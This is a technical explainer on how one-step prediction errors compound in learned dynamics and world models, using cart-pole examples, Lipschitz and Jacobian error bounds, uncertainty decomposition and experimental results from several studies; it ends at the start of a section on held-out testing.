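# Compounding Error in Learned Dynamics Models, and When Uncertainty Estimates Reveal It

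## Learned dynamics models and the two kinds of uncertainty

A learned dynamics model is a function, fitted to recorded data, that predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. Engineers use these models when nobody has accurate equations of motion for the system, or when a simulator based on those equations would take too much work. The model predicts one step at a time. To predict further ahead, the user feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so errors in early predictions carry into all later ones. Researchers call this growth of error compounding error.

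Some of these models are small networks that track a handful of numbers, while others generate video. The large ones are usually called world models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. A workable definition is a dynamics model that is large or serves as a simulator.

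### A cart and a pole

A standard small example is a pole attached by a free hinge to a cart on a frictionless track. The task is to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The manual for Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks, covers it on the page *Cart Pole*. The state $s$ at any moment consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action $a$ is a push of fixed force to the left or right. A transition is one recorded step, made up of a state, the action taken there and the state that followed.

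A reward is a number that scores a step. Here every step earns +1, so the total reward is the number of steps the pole stayed up. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 12° from vertical, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the state. A crude example is to always push the cart in the direction the pole is leaning.

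The same push changes the cart's velocity by different amounts at different pole angles, because the pole's centre of gravity affects how hard the cart is to move beneath it. A model has to pick up regularities of this sort from recorded transitions. In its simplest form it is a neural network $f_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, that outputs the next state directly:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

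The hat marks a prediction. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between predicted and recorded next states. The difference that remains when the model starts from a true state is its one-step error, $\epsilon$.

Many practitioners have the network predict the change in state instead, and add that change to the present state:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = s_t + f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

In *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017) explain why it helps to predict the change in state rather than the next state. When two successive states are nearly alike, the action seems to have almost no effect on the output, and the network has trouble learning what the action does. Suppose the model steps fifty times a second and the cart rolls at half a metre per second. The position changes by only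 one centimetre per step, so a network that copied its input would look accurate. Copying the input no longer works when the network has to predict the change. Longer time steps also help because each data point carries more information, but they make the function from one state to the next more complicated.

Neither formula is best for every system. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, compared them on several simulated robots, including a cart and pole, and found that the models' ranking varied by system. They advise testing several models for a new application.

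### From one step to many

A rollout is a multi-step prediction that composes the model with itself. If $f$ stands for the whole one-step model, in either form, then

$$\hat s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), \quad \hat s_{t+2} = f(\hat s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), \quad \ldots, \quad \hat s_{t+H} = f(\hat s_{t+H-1}, a_{t+H-1})$$

The number of steps $H$ is the horizon. Only the first input is a real observation. From the second step on, the model's input is its own previous output, which already differs from the true state by some gap $e$. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of models for quadrotor flight, attributes compounding to these inputs, which past errors have shifted off the true trajectory.

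How the actions are chosen also matters. An open-loop rollout uses an action sequence fixed in advance, such as left, left, right, left. In a closed-loop rollout, a policy chooses each action from the latest predicted state, so a prediction error can change the action. If the model predicts that the pole leans slightly left when the real pole would lean slightly right, the policy pushes left in the rollout but would push right in reality. The predicted and real trajectories then differ in their actions as well as their states.

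The cleanest definition of rollout error therefore uses the open-loop case. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) starts the true system and the model from the same state, applies the same action sequence to both, and measures the distance between their states after each step. If the system is deterministic, any distance is due to model error. Nagabandi and colleagues evaluated their model similarly, by replaying recorded actions through it and comparing the predicted states with the recorded ones.

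### What people use rollouts for

One use of a learned model is planning. The controller generates many candidate action sequences, rolls each one out in the model, adds up the predicted rewards and picks the best. A fixed sequence would soon drop a real pole because it can't respond to small deviations, so the controller executes only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. This scheme is called model predictive control. Each plan is an open-loop rollout, but the controller runs in closed loop with the real system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can greatly reduce the amount of real experience needed. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, the planner matched two leading methods that learn without a model, using 8 times fewer samples than one and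 125 times fewer than the other.

A policy can also be trained on simulated transitions from model rollouts, running on the real machine only occasionally to collect new data. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a unicycle robot, the Mini Wheelbot, that learned to race this way. After 11 minutes of real driving, its policy clearly outperformed a conventional predictive controller. The policy doesn't need the model after training, but *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research on such models, points out that it can keep biases learned from simulated experience.

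A third group of users wants the forecast itself. Lambert and colleagues fitted models to flights of a 27-gram quadrotor and to the walking gait of a four-legged robot, and tested how far ahead the predictions stayed close to the recordings. Others run a finished policy in a model to see how it behaves before they try it on hardware. Wang and colleagues warn that such a test is of little use unless the model is sufficiently independent of the policy and its simulated conditions cover the ones that matter.

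Model errors matter more in planning and policy training than in plain forecasting, because planning and policy training search for actions with high predicted reward. If the model wrongly predicts that some odd manoeuvre keeps the pole up, the search will tend to find that manoeuvre. This is called model exploitation. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) describes using a learned model as accepting the risk of bias in exchange for less interaction with the real environment.

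### How a rollout leaves its training data

An input is in-distribution if it resembles the model's training data, and out-of-distribution if it does not. The whole combination of numbers has to resemble the data. For example, a pole angle of 10° and a fast swing to the left may each be common in the data, but the two may never occur together while the cart is stationary.

A model of the cart and pole might be trained on random pushes. These usually topple the pole within a few dozen steps, and the episode stops once the lean passes 12°, so no recorded transition starts from a pole at 20°. Few transitions will have the cart far along the track with the pole still upright, since the pole has usually fallen by then.

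A rollout that starts from an upright pole can enter these regions in two ways. First, the actions may lead there. A good balancing policy keeps the pole up for hundreds of steps, which takes the cart to places that random pushing never reached, so even a model that predicted the first few steps perfectly would reach unfamiliar inputs. Nagabandi and colleagues likewise observed that their robots' random training trajectories looked very different from the ones the controller later produced. They therefore alternated between controlling the robot with the current model and retraining the model on the data this produced.

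The model's own errors can also take its predictions outside the training data. Suppose the actions would hold the real pole near 8°, but each prediction tilts it slightly too far. After enough steps, the predicted angle passes 12°. The real pole would have stayed within the familiar range, but the model now receives inputs that no training example covers, and its training doesn't constrain its outputs there. A network will still return four plausible-looking numbers, and the next prediction starts from them.

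Frauenknecht and colleagues distinguish two ways a rollout can fail. It can leave the region covered by the training data, or, more slowly, it can stay among familiar states while small errors add up over a long horizon. A detector of unfamiliar inputs could catch the first failure and miss the second completely.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction alone doesn't show how far to trust it, so many dynamics models also output a measure of uncertainty. The literature divides this uncertainty into two kinds, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate with two examples in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Nobody can say whether the next toss of a coin will come up heads or tails, and studying the coin for longer does not help. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can find out from a dictionary.

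Uncertainty like the coin's is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness in the system itself. The cart-and-pole simulator that Lambert and colleagues used had some, because at every step it added a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to each of the four state numbers. Even a perfect model of the physics would miss the next state by about that much. Uncertainty like the dictionary's is epistemic, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge. For example, a model whose data stop at 12° has epistemic uncertainty about how the pole moves at 20°. The physics is just as regular there, but the model has no data on it.

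The usual formal version measures uncertainty by entropy, $\mathrm{H}$, which is zero for a certain outcome and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Let $D$ be the training data and $J$ whatever remains unknown about how the system works. Then, averaged over the possible data,

$$\mathrm{H}(s_{t+1} \mid D) = \mathrm{H}(s_{t+1} \mid J, D) + \mathrm{I}(J;\, s_{t+1} \mid D)$$

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew $J$. The second term, called mutual information, is the epistemic part, which is the uncertainty that knowing $J$ would remove.

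Only epistemic uncertainty should indicate that a rollout has reached states the model cannot predict. In the noisy cart and pole, the random disturbance has the same size at every state, so a correct aleatoric estimate stays constant even when the rollout leaves the data. In a noiseless cart and pole, a correct aleatoric estimate is zero everywhere, including at 20°, where the model may be badly wrong. Aleatoric uncertainty still limits how precise any single forecast can be, but it can be large even where the model is as accurate as possible. Epistemic uncertainty should be low near plentiful data and high far from it. Frauenknecht and colleagues found roughly this pattern in one of their test systems when they compared an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, based on how much several separately trained networks disagree, with the actual mismatch between model and system. They add the condition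 that the networks must be flexible enough to represent the true dynamics, since otherwise error can persist where data are plentiful and the networks agree.

More data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although the term is commonly defined as the part that more data will remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a case in which every training example comes from one region, where outcomes are fair coin flips. In a second region, a hidden bit fixes the outcome. Uncertainty about the bit is epistemic on the formal definition, but a million more examples from the first region would not reduce it, while one example from the second would remove it completely. The cart and pole has much the same structure. Further episodes of random pushing, all cut off at 12°, give no direct evidence about 20°, but data from outside that range would help.

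Which kind of uncertainty a model faces also depends on what the state includes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that measuring an extra feature can resolve uncertainty that looked irreducible without it. If gusts of wind push the cart, they count as randomness for a model that receives only the four numbers, but could become largely predictable for one that also receives a wind reading.

In practice, nobody observes either quantity directly. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the numbers people compute only estimate the ideal quantities and can be highly inaccurate. They describe as misleading the common claim that epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs while aleatoric uncertainty does not. Chua and colleagues note that a network trained to output a variance, the standard estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, can output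 arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs, so that estimate may rise too. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, say a good method should give higher epistemic uncertainty in unfamiliar environments, but note that ensembles of networks do not guarantee this for extreme inputs.

Someone using a rollout therefore needs to know how fast the gap $e$ between predicted and true state grows with the horizon, and whether the model's reported uncertainty grows with it. The growth of $e$ depends on the fresh error $\epsilon$ at each step and on the system's own tendency to amplify small differences. The uncertainty does not always grow with the error. *Biased Dreams* (2026) compares two kinds of model. In one, the rollout became unstable and the uncertainty rose with the error. In the other, which predicts in a compressed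 internal state, the rollout drifted back toward familiar states, and the uncertainty fell while the predictions stayed wrong.

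## Why small one-step errors grow when predictions are fed back

A short derivation shows how the gap $e$ grows, given the new error $\epsilon$ added at each step and the factor $L$ by which the system multiplies small differences.

### The recursion

Write $F$ for the true system, so that $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)$, and keep $f$ for the learned model, so that $\hat s_{t+1} = f(\hat s_t, a_t)$. Both receive the same actions, and for now the system has no randomness. After one more step the gap is

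$$e_{t+1} = \| f(\hat s_t, a_t) - F(s_t, a_t) \|$$

The two terms differ in both the function and the starting state. To separate these differences, add and subtract $F(\hat s_t, a_t)$, the place where the true system would go if it started from the predicted state. The triangle inequality then gives

$$e_{t+1} \le \| f(\hat s_t, a_t) - F(\hat s_t, a_t) \| + \| F(\hat s_t, a_t) - F(s_t, a_t) \|$$

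The first part is the model's fresh error at the predicted state. The second is the old gap after the true dynamics have acted on it. Suppose the fresh error never exceeds $\epsilon$, and the system never moves two states further apart than $L$ times their previous distance. (Mathematicians call the smallest such $L$ the Lipschitz constant.) Then

$$e_{t+1} \le \epsilon + L e_t$$

A rollout that starts from a correctly observed state has $e_0 = 0$, so $e_1 \le \epsilon$, $e_2 \le \epsilon + L\epsilon$, $e_3 \le \epsilon + L\epsilon + L^2\epsilon$, and so on. After $H$ steps,

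$$e_H \le \epsilon \,(1 + L + L^2 + \cdots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\, \frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

or simply $H\epsilon$ when $L = 1$. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* proves the bound in this form. If the starting state is itself wrong by $e_0$, for example because of a noisy sensor, a term $L^H e_0$ joins the sum, as in the version that *SJEPA* (2026) gives for compact learned models.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ the bound takes these values:

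| $L$ | $H = 10$ | $H = 50$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

At ten steps the rows are still close. By fifty steps the first has settled at its upper limit of $\epsilon/(1-L) = 0.10$, the second has grown linearly, and the third is more than a thousand times the one-step error. Checking these forecasts only at short range would give little warning of the difference.

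A more accurate model lowers every entry in proportion but does not change the growth rate. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) likewise attributes the amplification to applying the dynamics repeatedly to an input that is already off, not to $\epsilon$ itself. At $L = 1.1$, halving $\epsilon$ means the error reaches the same size only about seven steps later.

Values of $L$ slightly above 1 are common in control problems. For example, when a one-metre pole with its weight at the tip is balanced upright on a fixed hinge, a small difference in tilt grows exponentially at a rate of $\sqrt{9.8/1} \approx 3.1$ per second. At fifty steps a second, the difference grows by a factor of about 1.06 per step and doubles roughly every eleven steps.

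### How pessimistic the bound is

The bound describes the case where every fresh error has its full size and pushes in the direction of the existing gap. Errors that point in different directions partly cancel. In one dimension, suppose each fresh error is $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ with equal probability, independently of the others. The typical gap is then

$$\epsilon \sqrt{\frac{L^{2H} - 1}{L^2 - 1}}$$

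or $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$ when $L = 1$. At fifty steps this comes to 0.023, 0.07 and 2.6 for the three values of $L$, against worst cases of 0.10, 0.50 and 11.6. Cancellation turns straight-line growth into square-root growth at $L = 1$. At $L = 1.1$ it lowers the curve by a factor of about 4.5, but the error still grows by 10% per step.

A trained network is a fixed function, so it makes the same error every time it receives the same state and action, and usually a similar error at nearby ones. If it slightly exaggerates the tilt of a pole leaning at 8°, a rollout that stays near 8° picks up that exaggeration at every step instead of a random error.

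*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) gives a worst case in which the model is off by a constant. The true system is $F(s) = Ls$ and the model is $f(s) = Ls + \epsilon$, and the gap between the predicted and true states equals the bound at every horizon. Tightening the bound in general therefore requires further assumptions about the errors or the system.

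### When the fresh error grows too

The derivation requires $\epsilon$ to hold at the predicted state $\hat s_t$. A low test error on recorded states does not establish this, because a rollout can reach states that the data never covered, such as a pole past 12°, where the model may be far less accurate. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) states explicitly that, in its own version of the recursion, the local error bound has to hold at the predicted successor and not just on the true trajectories. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, point out that a predicted state may be "fake", meaning that it cannot occur in the real domain.

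A simple way to include this loss of accuracy is to let the fresh error rise with distance from the data. Suppose the true trajectory stays in well-covered territory, so that the predicted state lies at most $e_t$ away from it, and suppose the fresh error rises by $k$ for each unit of that distance. The fresh error is then at most $\epsilon + k e_t$, and the recursion becomes

$$e_{t+1} \le \epsilon + k e_t + L e_t = \epsilon + (L + k)\, e_t$$

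The growth factor is now $L + k$. In a stable system with $L = 0.95$, and again $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound at step 50 is 0.18 and never exceeds 0.20 if the error added at each step is constant. With $k = 0.1$, the growth factor is 1.05 and the bound at step 50 is 2.09. The difference is easy to overlook after ten steps, when the two bounds are only 0.08 and 0.13.

As the gap grows, the model moves further from its training data and makes larger errors, which widen the gap again. A rollout can therefore diverge when $L + k$ exceeds 1, even if the real system would damp any disturbance. For a system with $L = 0.95$, $k$ must stay below 0.05 to avoid this, and even $k = 0.04$ raises the ceiling on the error from 0.20 to 1.0.

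The value of $k$ here is illustrative. The published bounds above assume one $\epsilon$ for every state that matters, and they don't measure how quickly a real network's error rises away from its data. A straight-line rise is also a simplification, because a network's error can jump at the edge of the data or flatten out when its outputs have a limited range. Some rollouts go badly wrong and later recover, and some latent world models pull their predictions back toward familiar states.

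### Systems with randomness

In a random system, one state and one action can lead to many next states, so the model predicts a probability distribution, and its error is the difference between that distribution and the true one. Asadi, Misra and Littman measure this difference with the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this is the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn one pile into the other.

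The Wasserstein distance is useful here because it accounts for how far apart two outcomes are, which the common alternatives ignore. In one example, the true system moves the state up or down by $c_1$ at random, and the model moves it up or down by $c_2$. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ differ even slightly, the two distributions don't overlap. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between distributions, is then infinite, and total variation, which measures how little they overlap, takes its maximum value of 1. The Wasserstein distance is $|c_1 - c_2|$, which is small when the model is nearly right.

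Their main theorem has the same form as the deterministic bound. Let $\Delta$ be the largest one-step Wasserstein error over all states and actions, $K_T$ the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics, and $K_F$ that of the model. The error after $n$ steps with a fixed action sequence is at most

$$\Delta \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \bar K^{\,i}, \qquad \bar K = \min\{K_F, K_T\}$$

The minimum appears because the proof can split the gap in two ways. The first, used above, adds and subtracts the true system's output at the predicted state. The second adds and subtracts the model's output at the true state. The second split evaluates the new one-step error at the true state, which the data are more likely to cover, but it bounds the growth of the existing gap by the model's Lipschitz constant instead of the true system's.

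Drift remains a problem with this second route. If the model's error changes by up to $k$ per unit of distance, the model's constant can be as large as $L + k$, which gives the same growth factor as before. The theorem can use the smaller constant only because it assumes that the bound $\Delta$ holds everywhere, including at states far from any data. For a network trained on a limited region, that assumption is hard to check and often false.

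Asadi and colleagues also extended the result to planning. Let $\gamma$, a number below 1, be the discount that makes later rewards count for less, and let $K_R$ be the most the reward can change per unit of distance between states. The error in a state's predicted total reward is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma K_R \Delta}{(1 - \gamma)(1 - \gamma \bar K)}$$

provided that $\gamma \bar K$ is below 1. Discounting can therefore keep the error in total reward finite even when the state error grows without limit, as long as the state error grows more slowly than the discount shrinks.

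To test whether the model's constant matters in practice, they trained networks on 15,000 transitions from a cart and pole and 10,000 from a pendulum, capping the size of the weights at various levels. They then trained policies inside these models and ran those policies on the actual tasks. Intermediate caps gave the best policies on both, probably because a very tight cap stops the network from representing the real dynamics, which raises $\epsilon$, while a loose one lets errors multiply.

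### Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents

A single number $L$ hides the direction of the error. Most systems stretch some differences and shrink others, and which ones they stretch depends on the state. For small gaps, a linear approximation keeps this information. Let $\delta_t = \hat s_t - s_t$ be the gap as a vector, with length $e_t$, and let $\eta_t$ be the fresh error as a vector. The Jacobian $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the present one, at step $t$. Then

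$$\delta_{t+1} \approx J_t\, \delta_t + \eta_t$$

Substituting this into itself from $\delta_0 = 0$ gives

$$\delta_H \approx \eta_{H-1} + J_{H-1}\,\eta_{H-2} + J_{H-1}J_{H-2}\,\eta_{H-3} + \cdots + J_{H-1}\cdots J_1\,\eta_0$$

To first order, each new error is multiplied by the Jacobians of all later steps, so the earliest errors have the most steps in which to grow or shrink. This linear approximation fails once the predicted state is far from the true state, because the Jacobians at the two states then differ.

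The product of Jacobians can be far smaller than $L^H$. Suppose one step doubles a gap in position and halves a gap in velocity, and the next step does the reverse. Each step has $L = 2$, so the scalar bound allows a factor of 4, but the two steps together leave every gap unchanged. A second example matters for the experiments below:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so repeated steps eventually shrink any gap, but a single step can lengthen a gap by 21% because an error in the second component also changes the first. With $L = 1.21$, the scalar bound on the gap's growth over ten steps is a factor of about 6.6, while the true factor is at most 0.02.

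The long-run average growth rate is the largest Lyapunov exponent:

$$\lambda = \lim_{H \to \infty} \frac{1}{H} \ln \frac{\| J_{H-1} \cdots J_0\, v \|}{\| v \|}$$

for almost any starting direction $v$. Small gaps shrink in the long run if $\lambda$ is negative and grow roughly like $e^{\lambda H}$ if it is positive. For a linear system with a constant matrix, $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the size of the largest eigenvalue. In the matrix above it is $\ln 0.5$, despite the brief growth.

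A chaotic system has a positive Lyapunov exponent even though its states stay within a bounded region. Nearby trajectories separate exponentially until they are about as far apart as the region allows, so even a much more accurate model extends the forecast only modestly. If errors grow by a factor of 1.1 per step and the forecast counts as lost once the error bound reaches 1, a model with a one-step error of $\epsilon = 0.01$ lasts about 25 steps, and one a thousand times more accurate lasts about 97. Even a perfect model would lose the trajectory if it started from a slightly wrong measurement, because the initial error contributes a term $L^H e_0$ that grows with the horizon $H$.

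Lambert and colleagues tried this on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions circle one point for a while and then switch to circling another. They trained on 100 noiseless trajectories of 500 steps and tested on 100 new ones over 200 steps. The prediction error oscillated at a size related to the distance between the two points instead of growing to infinity. In one example, the prediction ran ahead of the true trajectory in time without diverging from it quickly.

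In a chaotic system, a forecast's error can stay bounded even after the forecast has stopped tracking the real state. The model may reproduce the overall shape of the attractor, the set of states on which the system settles, but be on the wrong side of it at a given moment. *SJEPA* therefore treats long-horizon prediction as a separate requirement from one-step accuracy, to be tested with rollout error, divergence rates and, where appropriate, attractor statistics.

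### Linear systems with chosen eigenvalues

Lambert and colleagues also ran the most direct experimental test of this theory. They simulated three-dimensional linear systems, $s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + \text{noise}$, and set all three eigenvalues of $A$ to the same value $\rho$. They drew the entries of $A$ above the diagonal and all the entries of $B$ at random between −1 and 1. For each $\rho$, they trained networks on 100 trajectories and tested them on 100 others, giving the networks the recorded actions as inputs.

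For clearly stable systems, the error fell over the first steps and then levelled off rather than compounding, with similar curves for all $\rho$ up to about 0.25. Accuracy worsened sharply as $\rho$ approached 1. Above 1, the trajectories and predictions diverged so fast that the researchers could not usefully compute or plot the error.

This agrees with the Jacobian analysis better than with the scalar bound. The random entries above the diagonal mean that many of these matrices can enlarge a gap in a single step even at $\rho = 0.5$, as in the two-by-two example. The scalar bound then allows exponential growth, but the eigenvalues correctly imply that the error settles.

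However, the experiment doesn't completely isolate error growth. The researchers drew new matrices $A$ and $B$ for every trajectory, and the network couldn't determine which ones applied, so training couldn't remove all of the error. When they set $B$ to zero, so that the actions had no effect, the error fell about a hundredfold. The level at which the error settled therefore depended heavily on this design choice.

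The error also levels off partly because stable systems are simple. The effect of the starting state fades, and the true state ends up fluctuating around zero. A model that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural network on these systems, but it would be useless for control because it predicts the same outcome for every action.

Learning also gets harder near instability. The average size of the recorded states was 0.03 at $\rho = 0.5$, 1.3 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 201 at $\rho = 1$. Rescaling such a wide range of values makes it hard for a network to distinguish small differences. The sharp rise in error near $\rho = 1$ probably comes from both a larger growth factor and a larger $\epsilon$.

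Larger random disturbances raised the overall error but did not make the rollouts diverge faster. This matches the recursion, in which disturbances add new error at each step without changing the growth factor. Removing the default noise made little difference because the unpredictable matrices $B$ already accounted for most of the error.

The number of state dimensions affected compounding error mainly by changing the dynamics. Lambert and colleagues went from 3 dimensions to 9, 27 and 81 while holding $\rho$ at 0.5. Before they limited the size of the rows of $A$, the error compounded much faster in the larger systems, even though the eigenvalues had not changed. Each new state value was a weighted sum of more old ones, so one step could increase an existing error more. After they limited the row size, the larger systems still had a higher baseline error, but it no longer grew faster. Eigenvalues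 describe long-run behavior, but over a practical horizon, temporary error growth can matter just as much.

Changes to the network had much smaller effects. A single hidden layer of 32 units did slightly worse than the standard network, and three layers of 512 did slightly better. Training on ten trajectories worked nearly as well as training on a hundred. The researchers concluded that the system's dynamics usually affect long-range accuracy far more than the choice of model. That conclusion is best supported for these linear systems, where the network had little more to learn.

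### Robots

Lambert and colleagues found that a simulated cart-pole and a simulated quadrotor, both balancing around an unstable point, had similar error curves, while a simulated robot arm reaching for a target had a different one. In many of the simulations, the error grew at first and then levelled off or rose only slowly, but by then the predictions were mostly too poor to use for control.

The researchers also measured the one-step error from true states at each point along the trajectories. For the simulated robots, it fell as the controllers brought them close to their targets, where the training data were densest, as expected if $\epsilon$ depends on the data. For the linear systems, though, the error did not grow at later times, where the researchers had expected thinner coverage. The evidence that error rises steadily away from the data is therefore mixed, at least for data this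 simple.

All of these tests used recorded actions. When a policy instead chose each action from the predicted state, the error rose about tenfold in all the simulated robots. The recursion shows one way this can happen. If the policy's action changes by up to $L_\pi$ per unit of state difference, and the next state changes by up to $L_a$ per unit of action difference, the growth factor becomes

$$L + L_a L_\pi$$

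This too is a worst case. A policy that steers every state toward the same target could pull the predicted and true states together, because the gap's effect through the action would partly cancel its direct effect. The tenfold increase suggests that such corrections did not offset the additional errors in these tests.

Most of the real quadrotor flights lasted one to five seconds and ended in loss of control or a collision. Models trained on data from slower control loops predicted clearly better, even though each of their steps covered more time. In an unstable system, an existing error grows more over a longer step, so $L$ per step is larger. But the model needs fewer steps to cover the same number of seconds, so it adds fewer new errors. The actual movement in each step is also larger relative to the sensor noise.

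Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, measured the growth factor of the learned models themselves. They took pairs of encoded states, rolled both states in each pair forward 20 steps with the same actions, and divided the final distance between them by the initial distance. They summarized these ratios by the 95th percentile, which was about 3 for the cart and pole, or roughly 5.6% growth per step.

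Adding a training term that rewards agreement over several steps reduced the 20-step ratio on videos of moving digits from about 5 to about 1 and halved the prediction error. On the cart and pole, the error also fell, but the ratio stayed near 3. On a pendulum, the ratio fell only from 2.5 to 1.7. Ratios above 1 are not necessarily a defect, because an upright pole really does amplify small differences, and a model that shrank them would have the wrong dynamics. A ratio below 1 is reassuring only when the real system is also stable.

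### Errors that spread across a graph

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, apply the recursion to systems made of linked parts, such as software agents that call one another's tools. The state is a graph. Each node has a list of numbers, and the edges determine which nodes influence which. If the edges stay fixed, their growth factor is

$$L_X = L_\sigma\, \rho(A) \prod_\ell \|W_\ell\|$$

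Here $A$ is the graph's adjacency matrix, and $\rho(A)$ is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, which is greater for densely connected graphs. The matrices $W_\ell$ are the network's weights, and $L_\sigma$ is the Lipschitz constant of its activation function. For the 50-node graphs in the tests, $\rho(A)$ ranged from 2 for a chain to 49 for a graph in which every node links to every other.

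If the model also predicts the edges, a wrong edge sends information to the wrong nodes, and wrong node values lead to wrong edges. Let $e^X$ be the node error and $e^A$ the edge error. They grow together:

$$\begin{pmatrix} e^X_{t+1} \\ e^A_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} \le \begin{pmatrix} L_X & L_A \\ M_X & M_A \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} e^X_t \\ e^A_t \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \epsilon_X \\ \epsilon_A \end{pmatrix}$$

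The largest eigenvalue of this matrix sets the long-run growth of the bound. Suppose nodes and edges would each be stable alone, with $L_X = M_A = 0.9$. If each also passes a fifth of its error to the other, then $L_A = M_X = 0.2$ and the largest eigenvalue is 1.1, so the combined bound grows exponentially. The same reasoning applies to any state with parts that influence each other, such as position and velocity.

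In the experiments, a plain graph convolutional network, which updates each node from a combination of its neighbours, showed the worst error growth the formula allows. On graphs with a few highly connected hubs, its mean squared error was 0.59 after one step, 247 by step 8 and about $4 \times 10^{23}$ by step 32. The error grew even more on denser random graphs.

The other architectures showed almost none of this growth. Their 32-step errors stayed between about $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, although their estimated growth factors ranged from 8.7 for the chain to 225 for the complete graph. Even a factor of 8.7 would allow errors to grow about $10^{30}$-fold over 32 steps. The complete graph had by far the largest factor but the lowest median error.

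Song and Cai also disturbed the node values in the fixed-edge models, and the disturbances quickly died away, so these models were shrinking errors even though the bound allowed enormous growth. Multiplying the worst-case factors of every layer can overstate the real growth so much that the result doesn't help in choosing between models. It is more informative to follow a small disturbance through the model, as Song and Cai did, and as Bhand and Joshi did with pairs of states.

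### Errors from rounding in latent models

*WM-Quant* (Hammer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the source of the fresh error is known. Quantisation stores a network's numbers with only a few bits each, which makes the network smaller and faster but introduces rounding errors. The paper applies it to latent world models, which encode an image into a list of numbers and make all further predictions in that encoded form. It compares the quantised model's rollout with the full-precision model's instead of the true system's, so any gap between the two comes from rounding.

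One analysis of a quantised model uses the product of Jacobians and tracks three sources of error. The encoder introduces an error once, at the start, and every later step transforms it. The part of the network that processes actions introduces a new error at each step, and so does the part that predicts the next state. In measurements over five steps, addressing all three sources made the gap between the quantised and full-precision models grow much more slowly.

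In a planning task that required pushing a T-shaped block into position, the full-precision model succeeded in 98% of trials. Standard 4-bit quantisation with one of the stronger existing methods reduced this to 20%. The success rate rose to 81% when the early encoder layers and the action inputs were kept at higher precision and the rounding ranges were chosen to suit a whole rollout instead of a single step.

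At 3 bits, success was 56% with all three changes in place. Removing only the precise action inputs cut it to 24%, removing only the adjustment for whole rollouts cut it to 36%, and removing only the more precise encoder cut it to 53%. In this model, then, protecting the encoder, which introduces error only once, mattered less than the two changes aimed at errors that recur at every step. This order does not hold for every model. In a second model, whose encoder was more sensitive to rounding, removing the extra precision from the early encoder layers cut success on another task from 37% to 14%.

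Hammer and colleagues also explain why the same rounding may do less harm in a language model. A language model generates text by choosing one token, a word or piece of a word, from a fixed list at each step. A small internal error often leaves that choice unchanged, so the next step starts from the same token as it would have without the error. A latent world model instead passes its continuous numbers, including any errors, straight to the next step, so small errors disappear only if the dynamics shrink them.

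## Measuring error at each horizon and training to reduce it

The error bounds depend on quantities that are hard to determine for a trained network, so practitioners measure error growth directly by running the model on held-out recordings. The same test shows whether a change in training has helped.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, carried out such a test in unusual detail. Singh rebuilt the Robotic World Model, a recurrent network that Li, Krause and Hutter published in 2025 as a learned simulator for training robot policies. The data cover one four-legged robot, an ANYmal D, with one gait on flat ground. They consist of ten 20-second episodes at 50 steps per second. Each state has 45 numbers describing the robot's own body, and each action has 12. The network reads 32 true states and then predicts from its own outputs. Before training, the outputs, losses and gradients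 of the rebuilt network matched those of the published code exactly, so a copying mistake is unlikely to explain the results. (The title refers to a follow-up model, whose uncertainty estimates rank errors well but understate their size.)

### A test on held-out episodes

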